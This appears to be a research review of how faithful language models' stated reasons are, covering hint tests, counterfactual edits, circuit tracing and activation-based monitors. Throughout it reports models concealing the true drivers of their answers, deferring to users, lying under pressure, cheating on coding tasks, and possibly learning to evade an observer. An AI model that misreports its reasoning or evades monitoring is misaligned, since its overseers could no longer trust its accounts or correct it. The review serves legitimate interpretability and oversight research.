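On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap a lot, so this is weak evidence that the oldest model was the most faithful. On 30 medical questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations.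 It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

A doctor reading those explanations would get the wrong idea of what Claude had relied on. But the method can go wrong when concepts are correlated. If two details of a case convey the same information, removing one may not change the answer, even though the model relies on that information.

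### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also generate the edit itself. After predicting that a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, it might write that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Researchers can check this by giving it the edited case in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

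The researchers used cases with only two to four features, such as age and education, and had each model answer every possible combination. They therefore knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer. When they asked for a change without specifying that it be the smallest, the models usually gave one that worked, 97 per cent of the time for predictions about income. But many of the changes were far larger than necessary. When asked to change a cheaper house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46 per cent of the time. That house had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is correct, but it reveals very little about how much a house must change before o3 values it above $1.5 million.

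When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little, so a patient could reach the blood pressure the model had named and still get the same prediction. The success rate for income fell to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers didn't ask for it.

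Unstable answers don't account for most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of its unsuccessful changes failed with every wording. But the test demands more than an ordinary explanation provides. A model may correctly name blood pressure as a reason for its prediction and still be wrong about how far it would have to fall to change that prediction.

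Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on film reviews and on pairs of sentences that agreed or conflicted. Ten models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, edited each text to reverse their own answer. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they tested no very small models and set a stricter task.

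Larger models may just be better at editing text. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review will reverse almost any model's answer, so a model can succeed without self-knowledge. To test for this, researchers could have one model edit texts to reverse another's answers. If it did as well as the second model does at reversing its own answers, the successful edits would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

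### When the request for reasons changes the answer

All these tests assume that asking for an explanation does not change the answer. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, checked this assumption in a study of attitudes to affordable housing. Three language models played American residents who each had a political party and either rented or owned their home. The models rated their support for a housing project two miles away and one an eighth of a mile away, and indicated how they would vote on each.

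The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a short explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often each format with an explanation led to a different choice from the format without one, in 360 comparisons per model:

| Model | Choice first, then explanation | Explanation first, then choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | 17.0 points |
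| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | 33.9 points |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that giving reasons first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices. Some choices would have changed anyway, because every response was a separate run with some randomness. An explanation written after the choice can't have influenced it, so the first column is a better baseline than zero. Against that baseline, writing the reasons first had a large effect on Gemma and Qwen and a smaller one on Phi-4. Phi-4's high baseline may be due to randomness, or the model may have chosen differently because the instructions mentioned an explanation. Repeating the choice-only format would have shown which.

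Gemma's choices became less supportive by 0.36 points on a four-point scale and Qwen's by 0.16. Phi-4's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. All three models' explanations mentioned distance more often, by 14 to 34 percentage points, when the models wrote their reasons first. Writing about distance may have made Gemma's and Qwen's choices less supportive of the nearby project, but the study didn't test this.

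A chain of thought can therefore be faithful to the answer that follows it without explaining the answer the model gives when nobody asks for reasons. If a company's system approves loans without writing any reasoning, an auditor who asks it to reason first may be studying different decisions from the ones it normally makes.

### Omissions and false reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests count incomplete explanations as false. A short explanation can't include everything that influenced an answer. If it omits the professor's opinion, the reasons it does give may still have contributed to the answer.

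To find out whether they had, Zaman and Srivastava moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it. They then placed this reasoning after the original question, without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became. With *x* for the question, *h* for the hint, *c* for the original reasoning and *c*ₕ for the reasoning written after the hint, the two effects are

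indirect effect = p(hinted answer | x, cₕ) − p(hinted answer | x, c)

direct effect = p(hinted answer | x + h, c) − p(hinted answer | x, c)

The indirect effect is the hint's influence on the answer through the reasoning, and the direct effect is the influence that bypasses the reasoning. The indirect effect of the professor's hint was reliably above zero for all three small models and on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning helped produce the hinted answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

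Their other main argument is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and found that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 responses almost 90 per cent of the time. They argue that the hint was often missing only because a single response has limited room. But a model that mentioned the professor in 13 per cent of its responses would get the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Users normally read only one response. For the three small models, extra responses also made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or marked with a black square. The judge used to detect mentions found only 31 per cent of them, and only 36 per cent of those it reported were real.

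Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Readers can check the model's facts without hearing about the professor, but they need to hear about the professor to judge whether the model defers to authority. Otherwise they will wrongly expect the same answer when the professor names a different option. The objection also applies less to some of the other tests. Gemini's two arguments about the Ajay River contradict each other, and the coin-flip calculation contains a false result, so the problem in both cases is more than an omission.

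### Weak hints and unstable answers

Hint tests work only if the hint changes enough of a model's answers, and with newer models it may not. Chua and Evans already used a professor's opinion instead of the user's because the user's had less effect on the models of early 2025. If a model follows a hint on 2 per cent of 498 questions, there are only about ten explanations to examine, and some of those answers will have changed by chance.

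This happened with the sixth hint in Young's study, which moved the target option to the top of the list. It changed 186 of 5,976 answers, or 3 per cent, within the range that Chua and Evans observed without any hint. Young left it out of the comparison between hints. The other five still changed many answers in models released as recently as early 2026. Researchers could use more questions or stronger hints, but stronger hints are often more explicit, and a model may be more likely to mention them. Concept edits avoid this problem, because even a very capable model should change its answer when relevant facts change.

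Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. They cite random answers and sensitivity to wording, and warn that unnatural edits can make a model refuse to answer and that artificial inputs may contain patterns that help a model pass the test. They add that asking for an explanation can affect the decision, and the housing experiment supports this.

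A careful test can measure or reduce most of these problems. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question, and Mayne and colleagues tried 50 wordings. Researchers can add an irrelevant sentence to measure how often any change to the prompt alters the answer. They can also ask the model for reasons after it chooses, or compare its choice with one it makes without giving reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation credits certain words and removing them does not change the answer, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Their objections are strongest against a test that changes one input once and treats the result as final.

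### Testing against the model's own behaviour

A second classifier trained on the same task may rely on different cues than the language model does. Checking whether the language model's explanations name the classifier's cues would avoid the expense of testing the language model many times, but a correct explanation could fail the check. The SHAP text in the restaurant study had a similar flaw, because it described a separate model instead of the recommender.

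Cues chosen by people can mislead in the same way. In one version of their test, Kalyvas and colleagues had each model identify the key evidence for its answer before editing the text. The edits then overlapped more with the passages that annotators had marked as important, which alone would have suggested an improvement, but they reversed the model's answer less often.

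## Comparing stated reasons with the model's internal computation

An explanation can correctly predict the effect of every change to the input and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

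The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found two parallel calculations instead of that procedure. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

An input test would be very unlikely to expose the mistake. If 36 becomes 37, both methods give 96, and someone who believes the explanation will correctly predict the answer to any sum the model gets right.

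Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a possible reason for the wrong explanation. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

### How the researchers traced the calculation

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this with a "replacement model", which substitutes more readable parts for some of the original ones. The method has four steps:

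1. Train the substitute parts to imitate the originals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they consisted of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or sums that end in 5.
2. Run a prompt through the replacement model, correct for any differences from the original, and record which features strengthen or weaken which others.
3. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
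4. Suppress or insert features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement model, not Claude itself. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but answered "Sacramento" when the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones.

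The researchers also tested the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. It was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude could get that year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the role shown in the diagram.

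Lindsey and colleagues' traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also copies attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, from the original model without explaining it. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to interpret the trace of a prompt only tens of words long.

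The arithmetic case therefore shows that a model can give a false account of its computation, but not how often this happens. Other traces supported what the model wrote. For example, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation it claimed to have done. Because the method misses so much, failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than a positive finding. They had a positive finding in another case, where Claude was given a hint about the answer and worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

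### Finding what drives unexpected behaviour

Tracing starts from the model's internals. Adam Karvonen and colleagues started from its behaviour and then asked whether looking inside helped to explain it. In August 2026, they described a system called CHIVE in *Would this change your answer?* It finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it automatically:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
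2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
3. Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. The model answers each version another 30 times, and a different model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus has written.

An investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

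In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by a value called "max", rounds down, and adds a value called "min". With 10 and 2 as the values, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. These are some of the edits that Opus tried:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
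|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" renamed | about 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | about 7% |
| Both renamed "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | about 93% |
| Comment added on what the two values do | about 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | about 43% |

The names clearly drove the error, and both were needed to produce it at the usual rate. Asking Gemma to look for bugs also mattered, since it halved the error rate. Opus's explanation is less reliable on this point. It rules out the possibility that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because the error persisted after that request. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, and score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

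CHIVE also found stated reasons that didn't match what drove the model's answers. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. With the show at the end instead, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. As in the stocking study, position had a large effect that the stated reason left out.

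### Whether reading activations helps

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines activations as the lists of numbers a model computes between receiving words and producing them. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading them:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a passage of text.
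- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

In the test, an observer read a conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the two values would change Gemma's rate of making the error by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers used only clear cases, where the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some observers could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

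The scores below, known as AUROC, give the chance that an observer rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Observer's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
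| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any observer, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also found no benefit with Qwen3-8B or when they varied the number of consultations. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success.

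The main reason seems to be that the tools show what is present in the activations but not what causes what. The descriptions usually covered both the item in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but the text from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the two for only three of 479 true claims. It contained weaker clues for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but these mostly repeated what an observer could already work out from the conversation.

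A tool could also draw attention away from the real cause. A user asked Gemma about the goals that Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the observer had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

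In other cases the tool helped. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's text showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. The observer lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 50 to 25 per cent, and the claim was false. Across all the claims, the successes and failures roughly cancelled out.

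### Why the tools had worked on hidden behaviour

The same kinds of tools had worked well in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to hide something and an investigator tries to find it. In one example, researchers train the model not to reveal a particular word. An investigator can look at the concepts active as the model starts to answer and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. The training has left something anomalous in the activations, and the investigator's main task is to find it.

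Gemma's mistake about randomNum left no such anomaly. The words "max" and "min" were visible in the prompt, but it was hard to know that they caused the error, and the tools rarely supplied that information.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that if the causal information is in the activations, better tools or instructions could extract it. If it is missing from them, researchers would need to examine the model's weights or circuits. The study did not test methods that intervene on the model, such as the feature swaps in the Dallas example, because an observer who could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

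The result also applies only to behaviour that changes clearly when someone edits the prompt. Developers most need internal evidence where such an edit is hard to design, such as when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The tools might do better there, but nobody could check their findings against a known answer. Their failure in a case with known answers is a reason to be cautious.

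### Training models to acknowledge hints

If outside tools cannot identify what drove an answer, the model might learn to report it. Hase and Potts took chains of thought that had misled an observer, had the model rewrite them to state the hint's influence, and then trained the model on the rewritten versions. In one question, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her on the ground that the act was minor. After training, it still deferred to her but disclosed that it was doing so. It first argued that the act was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

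The training gains of 35 points for hints and 2 points for general questions come from separate experiments with different measures. The general questions used ordinary accuracy. For hints, accuracy would be misleading. If a hint changes 16 per cent of answers, an observer who always predicts "no influence" is right 84 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Hase and Potts therefore used

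G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

An observer who always predicts "no influence" scores zero, so the two gains can't be compared directly. On two of the four sets of general questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without explanations, not from better explanations.

The training also carried over poorly to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B, the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72, while the score for hints against one rose only from 53 to 57. A model that could tell what its answer depended on should have done well on both kinds of hint. The difference suggests that it had learned something narrower, perhaps to recognise a familiar kind of hint and admit to following it. Hase and Potts point out that language models may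 also have trouble with negation.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on much more varied material. Each model saw one of its own conversations, then answered yes or no to a claim about whether a specific edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models became much better at judging claims from new investigations. They also improved on hidden hints, which the training had not targeted. Hase and Potts, by contrast, saw no transfer between hints and general questions. On the new investigations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model that read the same conversations. The larger model had investigated itself to produce its training data, so it couldn't have been copying a stronger model's knowledge.

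Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The researchers tested this on conversations in which a user asked who was in the wrong in a dispute and gave an opinion. They then asked the model why it had reached its verdict and recorded how often it cited the user's opinion:

| Model | Opinion had changed the verdict | Opinion had made little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
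| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model had learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion almost every time, whether or not the opinion had changed the verdict. A test that examined only the changed verdicts would have missed this and recorded an improvement from 1 to 84 per cent. The larger model had learned to tell the two situations apart to some extent.

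On the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The models had learned to confidently describe specific edits that would change their behaviour, but the descriptions were often wrong.

### Self-prediction and access to internal states

A model that predicts its own behaviour may be relying on patterns that an outsider could also learn, such as a tendency to agree with users, or it may be reading the internal states that produced a particular answer. It could report a computation that its behaviour doesn't reveal, such as how it added 36 and 59, only if it could read those states.

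One way to test whether a model uses private information about itself is to train an outside model on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, which gave no sign that either used private information. This comparison is stricter than swapping in another model's explanation, because the outside model has been trained on the behaviour of the model it describes.

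*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role, in which it answers questions about what it does in its normal role as an assistant. Both roles use the same network, so the observer can draw on the activations behind the assistant's answers. The researchers trained the observer to predict facts about the assistant's answers and to work out hidden instructions the assistant had followed. Later training included predictions about edited prompts, produced with CHIVE.

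They then tested whether it could detect five kinds of behaviour, such as lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, and giving in to a user's opinion. These are the average AUROC scores when each method answered without reasoning first:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General training in honesty | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
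| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper interprets the last row as evidence of privileged access, since the other two models had the same training data but not the assistant's network. The gap is large, but those two models also did much worse than an outside model without that training, so they may have been poor at the task or learned badly from the data.

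Sharing a network with the assistant could also help the observer even if it doesn't read internal states. To detect that the assistant gave in to a user, the observer can judge the dispute itself and check whether the assistant's verdict differs. Because the two share a network, the observer's judgement is a good guide to what the assistant would have concluded without pressure. This would fit the results, since the observer's lead was among the largest on this task. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or only models the assistant, and suggest changing internal states directly to see whether the observer's reports change too.

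*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also cites work by Carl Guo and colleagues, in which trained self-explanations changed along with a model's behaviour even though the training answers stayed the same. Memorised patterns alone would not easily explain this result.

The observer lost its advantage when the methods could reason before answering, scoring 0.823 against 0.822 for an outside model reading the conversation. The study covered only one assistant, with its reasoning switched off, and one of the five tests had only 40 examples. It also scored only yes/no judgements, so we don't know whether the observer's explanations in its own words are accurate. The training also made the assistant more informative, raising the score for asking it directly from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers still advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the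 assistant might learn to evade the observer.

### Internal evidence in practice

Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve, which gives developers more reason to examine models' internal computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

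Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but this had proved difficult. By December 2026, the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible, and Anthropic was already using monitors based on tools that do this. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

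This is compatible with the CHIVE results, because monitoring a model is easier than explaining its behaviour. A monitor can be useful if it detects that a model is representing something suspicious, such as a plan to cheat, even if it can't identify the cause. Investigators can then edit the prompt to find out what produced the behaviour.
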